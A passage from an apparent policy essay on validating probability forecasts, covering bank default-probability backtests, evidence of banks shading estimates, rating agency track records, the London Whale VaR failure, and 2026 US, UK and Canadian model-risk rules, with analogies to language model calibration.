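Φ( (Φ⁻¹(0.01) + √0.12 × Φ⁻¹(0.95)) / √0.88 ) = 3.06%
```

It now takes about 31 defaults to reject the model instead of 16. (At the correlation of 0.19 that the capital formula uses for this PD, it takes about 37.) A supervisor has to choose between 16 and 31, and neither threshold is very good. The last column of this table shows how often the test would catch a bank that reports a PD of 1% when the true PD is 2%.

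| How defaults behave | Defaults needed to reject | Accurate PD rejected | PD of half the true figure rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| Correlation of 0.12 | 16 | 20% | 47% |
| Correlation of 0.12 | 31 | 5% | 20% |

If defaults are correlated, the simple test rejects an accurate model about one year in five. A test corrected for correlation avoids that, but in four years out of five it fails to detect a bank that reports half the true risk.

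A larger portfolio hardly makes a probability of default (PD) easier to validate. If a million borrowers defaulted independently, a default rate just above 1.0% would be enough to reject a PD of 1%. But when defaults are correlated, the threshold stays near 3%, because the same economic conditions affect all the borrowers that year. (A language model's errors on related questions can cluster in a similar way.) More years of data help, but slowly. If a PD of 1% is accurate, the average default rate over five years still has about a one-in-20 chance of reaching nearly 2%, even assuming that one bad year doesn't make the next more likely.

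The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection by supervisors from eleven countries, found that well-calibrated systems can easily fail tests that assume defaults are independent, while tests that allow for correlation catch only fairly obvious errors. Even five years of data, the minimum under Basel II, would leave the tests weak. The supervisors concluded that statistical tests alone could not validate a rating system, but that banks should still run them to find weaknesses.

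A long-run average default rate is a poor forecast for any particular year because it tends to be too high in a boom and too low in a slump. EU banks must base their default probabilities on long-run averages, but the Jeffreys test compares those probabilities with defaults in a single year. In a recession, the test may therefore reject an estimate that is accurate over the long run.

### Portfolios with almost no defaults

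Loans to very large companies or other banks may produce no defaults for years. Suppose a bank assigns a probability of default (PD) of 0.1% to each of 200 borrowers, whose defaults are independent. If the PD is accurate, 82% of years will pass without a default. If the true PD is 0.2%, twice the bank's estimate, 67% of years will still have none. One default in a year gives a p-value of 0.18, which isn't enough to reject the bank's PD, and two or more would occur in only 6% of years at the true PD of 0.2%. At the 5% level, a year without defaults can't rule out a true PD as high as about 1.5%, fifteen times the bank's figure.

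Banks with too few defaults to test their estimates have to use other evidence as well. The ECB expects them to compare their estimates with outside data where they can find any. It also expects them to examine individual defaults to see whether the model includes what caused them, without rewriting the model to fit a single case. The 2005 studies also recommend benchmarking, or comparing a bank's ratings with those from another source. This can be done without any defaults, but it shows only whether the bank agrees with others, and they may all be too optimistic.

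### A public table of forecasts and defaults

Banks also publish a comparison of PDs with defaults. CR9, a disclosure template on the website of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, is a backtest of PDs for each portfolio. Each row covers borrowers within a range of PDs and gives their average PD, how many there were, how many defaulted during the year and their average yearly default rate over at least five years. Anyone can use the table to plot something close to a reliability diagram.

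Interpreting CR9 is harder. A row might show 1,000 borrowers, an average PD of 1%, 22 defaults and a five-year average default rate of 1.1%. The Jeffreys test would firmly reject this PD, but the test that allows for correlation would not, and the five-year average suggests that an unusually bad year is a likelier explanation than a faulty model. If the five-year average were 2.2%, the evidence against the model would be much stronger. The historical column is therefore probably the most useful one, although five good years in a row could make a PD that is too low look accurate. CR9 also can't show whether a bank has been more optimistic than its competitors about the same borrowers. Researchers needed confidential data to find that out.

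### Evidence that banks shaded their estimates

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's gradual introduction of the new method. Forty-five banks adopted it, but each could move a loan portfolio over only after supervisors had approved the model for that portfolio. So for several years the same bank estimated PDs for company loans under both methods, but a lower PD reduced its capital requirement only for loans under the new one. Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under the new method and the other still under the old. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, so their PDs should have been similar.

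Probabilities of default (PDs) for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital requirements. For the median borrower, with a PD of 0.38%, correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. An error that large across a portfolio would be a severe deficiency on the ECB's later scale.

The lower PDs were also less accurate. From 2008 to 2012, PDs averaged 1.8% for loans under the new method, while the yearly default rate ranged from 2.1% to 3.0%. For the same banks' other loans, PDs averaged 2.6% and the yearly default rate ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. The largest proportional error was in the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, where lowering the PD saves the most capital. The average PD there was 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted.

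Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital if the formula had used realized default rates. This probably overstates the effect of shading, since the period began with a recession and PDs are long-run averages. But a recession can't explain why two banks disagreed about the same company, or why PDs fell short of default rates only for loans where they affected capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they gave lower PDs, which suggests that they knew about the risk, though the interest data cover only a small part of the sample. Among loans under the new method, banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company than banks with more.

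It is less clear why the PDs were so low. Banks do not seem to have cut the PDs of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new method. The underestimates were larger for loans made after the reform, so a plausible explanation is that banks left unfavorable judgments about new borrowers out of the model's inputs. Banks might also have put forward their most optimistic models first, which would produce a similar pattern without anyone changing individual estimates. The models under the new method were slightly better at separating defaulters from other borrowers, so a supervisor who looked only at discrimination would have preferred them despite their worse calibration.

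In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) found a related pattern in the United States. Banks often share a large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each reports its own PD for the borrower. Using reports from 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

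Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, and across whole portfolios the PD gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached about one percentage point. A gap that large substantially reduces the capital a bank must hold. The researchers calculate that lowering a typical loan's PD from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces its risk-weighted value from 90% of the loan to 75%.

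The link with capital remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because banks with little capital are more relaxed about risk. The link was also stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares, where banks have more room for judgment. The PDs of weakly capitalized banks explained less of the variation in their loans' interest rates, so these banks seem to have priced loans using information they left out of their PDs. The study compares banks only with one another, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which banks were right. Some of the banks were still preparing to use their models for capital requirements, although they already had a reason to develop favorable ones.

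Disagreement between banks is not in itself evidence of shading. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, also found that PDs for the same loans differed widely among nine large American banks, but only a few of the banks were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes the spread partly to differences between credit models, and also to incentives and private information. The evidence for shading is the link between low PDs and the capital they save, which appears in both countries.

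Plosser and Santos point out that banks had discretion over their models and faced no specified penalty if the models performed badly. The VaR backtest, by contrast, has a published table of penalties. A similar table for default probabilities would be hard to justify because the statistical tests are weak. It would often penalize accurate banks in a recession and miss many inaccurate ones at other times.

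### The output floor

Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's models can reduce its risk-weighted assets. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standardized approach, in which regulators set the risk weights. If a bank's models produce €60 billion and the standardized approach produces €100 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion. The reforms also raised the minimum PD for company loans from 0.03% to 0.05%.

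Under a regulation adopted in 2024, the EU is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may count loans to companies without an external credit rating at 65% of their value instead of 100%, if it estimates their PD at 0.5% or less. This concession matters because few European companies have such a rating. It also makes the floor depend partly on the bank's own estimates, which the floor is meant to guard against.

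The floor doesn't depend on default data, statistical tests or judgments about a bank's motives, so it works equally well in a portfolio with no defaults. But it does not make PDs more accurate, and it constrains a bank with truly safe borrowers as much as one that has understated its PDs. It may also miss moderate understatement. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49.0% for loans under the new method and 61.6% for the same banks' loans under the old one. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different loans, but the ratio is about 80%, so a floor of 72.5% would have had no effect.

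## Credit rating agencies: published track records for forecasts that others rely on

Rating agencies grade bonds from AAA for the safest down to C or D. An agency doesn't own the bonds it grades, so investors who trusted a wrong grade take the loss, whereas a bank that underestimates a borrower's risk loses its own money if the borrower defaults. The bond's issuer usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency a reason to be generous. American courts gave agencies little reason to be careful, because a plaintiff had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) explains that plaintiffs faced this standard because agencies had successfully defended ratings as opinions protected as free speech.

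Of the financial cases, credit rating agencies are the most similar to frontier developers. Both supply judgments that others act on, and both bear little of the loss when those judgments are wrong. However, agencies are paid by the companies they grade, while developers' revenue comes largely from people who rely on the model's answers.

### What American agencies publish

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 required agencies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose how their ratings had performed over short, medium and long periods. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 called for statistics that investors could compare between agencies. The resulting requirements, described in the SEC's *Rule 17g-1 and Form NRSO Supporting Statement*, are that agencies report transition and default rates over one, three and ten years in Exhibit 1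 of their registration form, Form NRSRO, using a format the SEC prescribes. Agencies were still publishing their exhibits in 2025, including Egan-Jones in its *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification*.

Each row of the table covers the issuers that had a particular grade, such as BBB, at the start of the period. The columns show what percentage of them had each grade at the end, defaulted, paid off their debt or lost their rating for another reason. Anyone can use the table to check whether issuers with lower grades defaulted at higher rates and how often ratings changed.

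Some rows contain very few issuers. One table in Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) has seven AAA financial firms and four rated AA+. Zero defaults among seven independent firms would still be consistent, at the 5% level, with a true default rate of up to 35%.

A more basic limitation is that Exhibit 1 contains no forecasts, unlike the CR9 table that banks publish. If 3% of BBB issuers default, Exhibit 1 doesn't show whether the agency expected 1% or 5%.

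### Testing a grade that isn't a probability

EU law requires agencies to test their methods as well as publish results. *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires agencies to validate their rating methods using historical experience, including backtesting. A further regulation, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 7 Assessing that a credit rating methodology is subject to validation* (2012), requires quantitative evidence that a method can distinguish between risks.

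The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, explained what this involves in its *Guidelines on the validation and review of Credit Rating Agencies’ methodologies* (2016). These guidelines appear to still be in force. ESMA replaced its guidance on periodic reporting and on internal controls in 2026, but neither Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA guidelines on the submission of periodic information* (2026) nor A&O Shearman's *Official translations of ESMA guidelines on internal controls* (2026) lists the validation guidelines as repealed.

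Under the guidelines, ESMA normally expects four tests. The accuracy ratio measures how well the grades rank default risk. It equals twice the AUROC, minus 1, so 0 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. The binomial test compares expected with actual defaults in one grade, and the chi-square test does so for all grades together. A transition matrix, like the one in Exhibit 1, shows how stable the ratings are. An agency may use other tests if it explains why.

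Suppose an agency rates 1,000 companies in three grades, and twice as many default as it expected.

| Grade | Companies | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Chance of at least this many if the expectation is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 500 | 1 (0.2%) | 2 | 26% |
| Middle | 300 | 6 (2%) | 12 | 2% |
| Low | 200 | 20 (10%) | 40 | 0.002% |

The accuracy ratio would have been 0.66 if defaults had matched expectations. With twice as many it is 0.68, slightly better, because the same proportion of defaulters came from the low grade and fewer of the survivors did. The chi-square test adds up the squared error in each grade divided by its variance:

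```
χ² = (2 − 1)²/0.998 + (12 − 6)²/5.88 + (40 − 20)²/18 = 29.3
```

If the expectations were right and defaults were independent, this figure would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time, so the test decisively rejects them. Clustered defaults weaken this evidence, as they do for a bank's PDs, and ESMA suggests the Vasicek model as an additional check. An agency that reports only its accuracy ratio leaves all of this out. CI Ratings, in *Higher Ratings Show Lower Default Rates and Greater Stability*, cites the ratio as verification that it ranks risks well, which is a fair use of it.

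Several agencies objected that they don't make forecasts of this kind. They said a rating is a relative opinion, meaning that a BBB company is safer than a BB company, and doesn't imply a particular default rate. Moody's Investors Service complained in its *Comments on European Securities and Markets Authority Discussion Paper* (2016) that ESMA's proposal assumed that ratings are precise. Another agency told ESMA that the yearly default rate for its B grade could be anywhere from near zero to 20%, depending on the economy, and still fit the grade's definition. It feared that its committees would start choosing ratings to hit a default rate instead of comparing companies with their peers.

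ESMA replied that agencies could define their expectations as ranges and base them on past performance. It also noted that every alternative test of predictive power anyone had suggested was really a test of order or stability. I think ESMA's answer is right in principle, but a wide enough range makes the test useless. With 100 companies in the B grade and an upper limit of 20%, it takes 28 defaults to reject the agency's expectation at the 5% level, compared with eight if the agency had expected 4%.

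The agency also sets its own expectations and thresholds for concern, and the guidelines don't require it to publish either. It doesn't have to change its method when results breach a threshold. Where defaults are scarce, the agency may merge grades, use a longer period or count milder events than default. These are sensible ways to get more data, but each gives the agency another choice that affects the result.

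A language model that says "probably" raises the same difficulty, and the same tests apply. A tester can first check whether answers with "almost certainly" are right more often than answers with "probably", and whether those are right more often than answers with "possibly". The tester can then check whether each word means the same thing across subjects. If "probably" answers are right 85% of the time in history and 55% in tax law, the word means different things in the two, even though the order may hold within each. To test whether "probably" answers are right as often as the word implies, the developer would have to declare in advance what range of accuracy it covers. If the developer said 65% to 85%, then 110 correct answers out of 200 in tax law would refute the claim, since a model that was right 65% of the time would do that badly only about once in 500 tests. The same result would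 not refute a declared range of 50% to 100%.

### Why good track records missed the mortgage failure

The worst failure of ratings involved securities built from home loans. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in layers. The junior layers took the first losses, so the senior layer could earn a AAA rating even if many borrowers were risky. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

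A downgraded security doesn't necessarily default. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked mortgage securities issued up to 2008 without government backing and found that those initially rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. That is a lot for a grade that was supposed to be almost free of risk, but much less than the downgrades suggest. How badly the ratings failed therefore depends on whether they are judged by downgrades or by losses.

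The senior layer was very sensitive to the assumptions behind its rating. Suppose junior investors absorb the first 20% of a pool's losses, and each default costs half the loan. The senior layer then loses money only if more than 40% of borrowers default. In the Vasicek model, the chance of that is:

```
Φ( (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(0.40)) / √ρ )
```

Here PD is the chance that a borrower defaults over the life of the loan.

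| PD | Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the senior layer loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 2.9% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 8.5% |

A moderate error in estimating the risk of a single loan becomes far larger in a security built from thousands of loans. Doubling the probability of default makes the senior layer almost 60 times as likely to lose money. If the correlation between defaults is also twice as high, the risk is about 170 times the original estimate.

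A record without losses could not reveal this error, because a senior layer with a 2.9% chance of a loss would still have a 97% chance of avoiding one. Thousands of such securities added little evidence, since they all depended on the same housing market. Their records came from years of rising house prices, when struggling borrowers could sell or refinance. Many of the loans were also of newer, riskier types, and the long record of AAA corporate bonds had little bearing on them.

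A rating agency can publish a longer track record only after it has accumulated one. Morningstar Credit Ratings' *Form NRSRO Annual Update*, for example, gave no ten-year table for commercial mortgage securities because the agency had not been issuing letter grades for long enough. A new language model has a similar problem, since its predecessor's record may not apply to it.

Issuers' payments probably made matters worse, because an issuer could take its business to whichever agency offered the best rating. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities that often repackaged layers of other mortgage securities. It found that a leading agency had frequently made the AAA layer larger than its own model implied. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated securities met only the agency's default-rate standard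 for AA. The securities with larger adjustments later had more severe downgrades. Because the agency had numerical standards for its grades, a validator with access to its model could have found the discrepancy before any security defaulted.

### What changed after the reforms

We can't tell from the crisis whether the 2006 Act worked, because agencies began registering under it only in September 2007, after investors had bought most of the bad securities. There is more research on Dodd-Frank, which made it easier to sue agencies and easier for the SEC to punish them.

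Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings before the law passed in July 2010 with ratings from then until May 2012. After they adjusted for the condition of the companies and the economy, the odds that a bond had a speculative grade (below BBB−) were 1.19 times as high in the later period. Markets also reacted less to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. The response to upgrades didn't change.

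The researchers attribute these results to one-sided penalties. An agency may face a lawsuit for giving a high grade to a company that then defaults, but not for giving a low grade to one that survives. Agencies therefore protected themselves by grading lower, and investors learned to discount the downgrades. All the effects were stronger in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share and its two larger rivals had more reputation to protect. That pattern supports the explanation because a general change in the economy would not obviously produce it.

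Their result on "false warnings", speculative grades for bonds that don't default within a year, is less persuasive. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the law. But most speculative-grade bonds don't default in any given year, so even perfectly calibrated ratings would produce many such warnings.

Other studies give a mixed picture:

- *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that Standard & Poor's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable, the opposite of the corporate result.
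- Dodd-Frank also ended an exemption that had let companies give agencies private information. According to research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), companies then shared less bad news and downgrades became less timely.
- Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less than similar companies without ratings, apparently because they feared another downgrade.

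None of this is good evidence about the effects of publishing track records. The SEC didn't adopt the standardized Exhibit 1 until 2014, two years after the corporate bond study's data end. The study mainly tests the effect of threatened lawsuits and sanctions. It suggests that a calibration duty that penalized only overconfidence could push developers toward models that hedge too much.

### Europe's public database, and who checks it

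In the EU, ESMA itself calculates default rates and transition matrices from the ratings that agencies send it, and publishes them twice a year in a free database called CEREP. Investors can use the database to compare agencies, types of bond and regions in one place (ESMA, 2018). An agency therefore can't choose a flattering method of calculation, but it still supplies the data.

Published performance data can be wrong for years. ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2026) describes a case at Moody's German subsidiary, which reports for the group's EU agencies. A manual error during a system update in 2018 excluded 2,702 ratings from the performance statistics. ESMA noticed 302 of them in 2019, and Moody's found the other 2,400 later that year. Moody's decided to discuss only the 302 in its reply to ESMA that December. It disclosed the rest in March 2024.

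Moody's also found in 2019 that 6,639 ratings and 87,483 rating actions, such as upgrades and downgrades, were missing from ESMA's public ratings platform. In 2022, ESMA identified 404 rating actions that Moody's had wrongly marked as not involving a default. These errors matter most for a track record because they can make the default rate look too low. ESMA's decision doesn't include an estimate of how far the errors distorted the published rates.

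The breaches occurred because no one at Moody's was required to review the files that ESMA's system sent back listing the errors in each submission. Moody's software downloaded and stored them automatically. The compliance department also didn't include the reporting in its regular monitoring. ESMA (2026) attributed the breaches to negligence and fined the subsidiary €2.145 million, a little over 1% of its 2025 revenue. The ratings on Moody's own website were unaffected.

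It is much less clear whether investors use these statistics. Their weaker reaction to downgrades after 2010 shows that they adjust to how agencies behave, but they could have learned this from experience rather than from the statistics. In the Moody's case, ESMA and the company found the errors in the performance statistics, and the decision mentions no investor who noticed that thousands of ratings were missing. This is only weak evidence that investors don't examine the statistics closely, since an outsider would have had trouble spotting the gap.

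Investors may also have had reasons to buy highly rated bonds regardless of the agency's record. For decades, financial regulations used ratings to decide what some institutions could hold and how much capital they needed. These institutions needed bonds with the right grade, and a more accurate agency might have refused to give a bond that grade. Dodd-Frank required American regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, and Dimitrov and colleagues note that some changes took effect only in 2013.

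## Independent challenge in banks, and the exclusion of generative AI in 2026

A track record exposes a bad model only after somebody has lost money. Reviewers who inspect the model beforehand may find the fault sooner, as they could have with the mortgage securities that an agency rated AAA contrary to its own standard. From 2011 until April 2026, American bank supervisors expected banks to have such reviewers for nearly every model they used. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set this out in guidance usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

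### What the 2011 guidance asked for

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be a person's judgment, as long as the output was a number. The definition covered value-at-risk and default models, as well as much simpler ones, such as a model that predicts how much cash a branch will need.

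Validation had three parts, which can be illustrated with a model that predicts which car loans will default. To assess the model's conceptual soundness, a reviewer asks why the builders chose their variables and whether loans made in good years are a useful guide to defaults in a recession. Ongoing monitoring checks that the software still runs as designed, that borrowers still resemble those in the original data and that loan officers aren't constantly overriding the result. Outcomes analysis compares predicted with actual defaults, so a test of calibration belongs here. The other two parts matter most while there is little data on outcomes.

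The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. This depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", a phrase the law firm Orrick quotes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A reviewer has poor incentives if their bonus depends on the trading desk's profits, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the desk can ignore their objections. Orrick notes that the guidance went into detail on reporting lines, pay and reviewers' authority to challenge developers.

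Under SR 11-7, banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought. A vendor could keep its code secret, but banks were to expect it to provide test results, a clear account of the product's limitations and continuing analysis of how its predictions turned out. This is close to requiring developers to disclose calibration, except that the duty fell on the bank, which had to obtain the information from the vendor.

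### The London Whale

Nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a badly flawed VaR model for the bank's Chief Investment Office. The office invested deposits the bank had not lent out, and its London group also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Its positions became so large that other traders nicknamed one of the group's members the London Whale. The group's portfolio lost about $6.2 billion in 2012. In early 2013, the bank's management task force and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report on what happened.

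In January 2012 the portfolio's risk pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million. The Senate investigators found that senior executives, including the chief executive, temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for a new model. The bank's Model Review Group approved that model at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, though the traders had not reduced their positions. By the end of March they had roughly tripled them, from $51 billion to $157 billion in net face value.

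The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to calculate how much a rate had changed relative to the average of its old and new values. It divided by their sum instead:

```
intended:  (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)
used:      (new − old) / (new + old)
```

If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, the intended formula would give a change of 18%, but the spreadsheet gave 9%. It halved every change, so markets looked half as volatile as they were. The task force concluded that the error had probably lowered VaR, but did not establish by how much. The investment office had expected a lower figure because it considered the old model too conservative, so the error may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

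On paper, the bank had independent review. The Model Review Group sat outside the investment office, but the task force found weaknesses at each stage:

- The person who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and worked with too little support.
- The reviewers asked for only limited backtesting and did not analyze the results properly.
- They knew about the manual spreadsheets. The investment office was supposed to automate the process but never did, and the bank used the model regardless.
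- The office pressed for a quick approval. The task force saw some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought they may have been readier to overlook operational flaws.

The reviewers had a separate reporting line but too little influence, and they were judging a model that would end an embarrassing breach. In February, a different model, the bank's Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates the loss in an extremely bad year, had also indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A senior risk official in the investment office called the result "garbage". The estimate came close to the eventual loss partly by luck, but such a wide gap between two measures of the same portfolio should have prompted someone to find out which was wrong.

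The faulty model was only one cause of the losses. The traders chose the positions, and managers mostly tolerated breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels. Senate investigators counted more than 330 of these breaches in the first four months of 2012. But the new VaR model ended one of the few that had reached the bank's top executives.

The model change also misled investors. In April 2012, JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter and did not mention that the model had changed. In May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that makes a portfolio look much safer, and require banks to disclose it. The same safeguard would suit calibration. A developer whose ECE halves between two system cards may have improved its model, or may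 have changed the questions or the bins. Readers can't tell which unless the developer also reports the new model's score under the old method.

American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013, and the American derivatives regulator fined it another $100 million in October. The cases rested on rules against unsafe banking practices, poor internal controls, misstated accounts and market manipulation, so regulators did not need SR 11-7 to punish the bank after the loss. The guidance was more useful beforehand, when an examiner could point to a weak review and tell a bank to fix it.

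### What replaced it in April 2026

The three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is shorter and gives banks much more discretion. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Orrick puts the earlier threshold at $1 billion. Smaller banks may still find the guidance relevant if they rely heavily on complex models.

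The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models, so the law under which JPMorgan was fined still applies. But an examiner who finds a weak review can no longer criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner has to show that the weakness is unsafe or illegal, which is much easier after a loss.

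The old regime drew reasonable complaints. According to Orrick, both banks and the OCC thought that examiners were applying SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell those banks that it did not require them to validate every model annually. The president of the American Bankers Association called the revision's changes "necessary, practical and actionable" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

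Much of the substance is unchanged. Validation still has the same three parts and generally comes before a model's first use. If a bank needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell users about the model's limitations and restrict or monitor its use more closely. Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Incentives are no longer one of the three conditions, though the agencies still mention conflicts of interest between those who build models and those who validate them.

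The agencies now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The London Whale case partly supports this view, since JPMorgan had the right structure and the review still failed. But it failed partly because people who wanted a lower risk estimate could pressure the reviewers, and separate reporting lines and pay are the usual protection against that. A reviewer who works for the model's owner will sometimes have to risk their career to do a rigorous review.

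### The footnote on generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions by itself. The agencies explain that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope, so a bank that uses machine learning to score car loans has guidance for validating the score, but not for validating a language model that reads the applications and summarizes them for the loan officer. The agencies leave the bank to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through its own risk management.

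Novelty is an odd reason for less scrutiny, since banks have the least experience with new kinds of models. A better argument for the exclusion is that a validation can take months, and the vendor may replace the model before it is finished. Detailed expectations written for default models could have forced banks to produce documents that nobody could use. Even so, the agencies could have kept the general principles, which are flexible enough, and left out the procedures. One commentator in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI by themselves.

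A language model might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The new definition still requires a model to produce "quantitative estimates", and a language model that summarizes a loan application produces text. If it adds that it is 90% sure of the applicant's income, that number looks much more like a traditional model's output, and a bank could test it much as it tests a probability of default.

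Supervisors continued to ask about AI, and by June 2026 they had begun to raise it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners could use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks.

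The federal agencies had said in April that they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, generative and agentic tools included. In November the OCC published a framework for examiners, meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what the law calls artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Riskier uses may warrant more independent validation.

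The framework restores some of the old principles in a weaker form. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that parts of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems, and that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates them for reasons such as outputs that vary between runs and vendors that update their models continuously. Monitoring may cover rare failures that could do serious harm as well as average performance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) makes clear that none of this creates an expectation for banks. An examiner may ask who validated a language model, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have it validated.

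### Britain and Canada kept AI in scope

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models. Their definition of a model resembles the American one of 2011 but includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that writes text. The regulator decided against a separate principle for AI. Instead, it expects banks to consider features such as poor explainability when they judge how complex and risky a model is, and riskier models get closer review. Validation must be independent, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework.

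Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, issued the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

| | Main coverage | Generative AI | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, SR 26-2 | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Excluded by a footnote | Since April 2026; no criticism for non-compliance alone |
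| UK, SS1/23 | Banks with approved internal models | Not named, but the definition allows for text outputs | Since May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Inside the definition, as an AI method | From May 2027 |

Neither the British nor the Canadian document specifies how a bank should measure a language model's calibration. But under both, a supervisor can ask for the validation of a language model, as with any other model. A large bank that operates in all three countries will probably have to build a process for Britain and Canada that nobody requires in the United States.

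### Validating a model the bank can't open

Most banks that use frontier models buy access from a developer. They see the model's outputs but not its training data or internal workings. The American guidance says that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still calls it sound practice for the bank to understand a model's design and data, validate it, and keep checking its results. Those passages apply to traditional vendor models, but they are a fair starting point for language models too.

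Suppose a bank uses a purchased model to read company accounts and report each firm's annual debt payments, with a stated confidence for each answer. Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to check. The validator can't examine how the developer chose its training data, and access to the model's billions of parameters would reveal little about why it misreads a footnote. When theory is of little use, the agencies suggest benchmarking against other models. The bank could have a second developer's model read the same accounts and investigate disagreements. This comparison would miss errors that both models make, which may be common if their developers trained them on similar text.

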